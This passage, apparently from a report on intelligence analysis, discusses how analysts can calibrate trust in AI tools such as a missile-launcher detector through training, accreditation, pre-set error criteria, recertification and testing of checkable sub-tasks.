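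The best evidence that training works is indirect. Wrong AI advice misled West Point cadets less often than it misled the public, but Kahn and colleagues could not show that training was the reason. General lessons about why tools fail can also backfire. Students in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues came to rely more even on bad aids after such lessons. A course on the launcher detector would do more good if analysts practised on its actual errors and had to predict which new flags were wrong. Their scores on those predictions would also show whether the course had worked. But a new version of the detector could make some of the lessons wrong.

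CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that people who use military decision-support systems in lethal operations first pass a qualifying examination. A similar requirement might be reasonable for analysts whose work contributes to targeting, but it would be excessive for those using a tool that summarises news.

### Local testing and accreditation

Individual analysts can't test every tool. Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal UK accreditation programme with minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and a record of bias. Each organisation would then test a system on its own problem, using a process the programme had accredited. This division makes sense because a central office can't know how a detector performs on every kind of terrain.

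The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), on AI models for scientific work, bases assurance on criteria that an organisation sets in advance for a specific task and conditions. This stops managers from lowering the standard once they see the results. Suppose an agency requires that fewer than 5 per cent of a detector's flags in forest be wrong. Even if every flag it checks is correct, the agency has to check 59 before it can be 95 per cent confident that the detector meets the standard (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). To be equally confident about the detector in desert, the agency would have to check another 59 flags there.

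Testing also has to continue after approval. CSET recommends regularly recertifying units that use these systems and recording flaws and user mistakes. This takes staff time and slows the introduction of new models. Commercial secrecy can make testing harder, and the National Academies note that closed models and restricted data often prevent rigorous validation.

An official certificate may affect trust in ways its issuers don't intend. Dreslin and Baweja cite research in which certification raised novices' trust but could lower experts' trust if they saw it as marketing. The cadets relied more on an adviser described as tested, even though it was no more accurate. A certificate that gives the error rate for each task would give novices and experts a better basis for judging a system than the word "approved".

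### When nobody learns the answer

Calibration may be impossible for mysteries, because there may never be an outcome to compare with a tool's 80 per cent estimate. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty no system can eliminate.

People can still test the parts of the work that have checkable answers. Before a model can conclude that the launchers will move, it has to find the relevant reports, translate them and link them to the right missile unit. An agency can measure the model's errors on each of these tasks, and a failure on any of them is a good reason to doubt the conclusion. Even perfect performance on all three doesn't prove the conclusion right, because the model could still give far too much weight to fuel deliveries.

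Past cases can test that last step, as long as the model hasn't already learned how they ended. An agency could also have the model forecast events that will resolve within weeks, but it would need many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated model that makes 20 forecasts at 80 per cent could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 right. A model that was right only 65 per cent of the time would land in the same range more often than not. The forecasts also have to resemble the question at hand, because a model that predicts routine military exercises well may be poor at predicting a war.

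The objection therefore holds for some final judgements but not for most of the work that leads to them. An analyst can have calibrated trust in a model's searches and translations. She has much less evidence of the model's reliability when it predicts that the president will order the launchers forward, so she would do better to examine its argument than to rely on the percentage it gives. One of Hughes and colleagues' participants suggested using AI to estimate the accuracy of past key judgements. That could gradually give agencies more scored cases to learn from, though someone would have to check the scoring.
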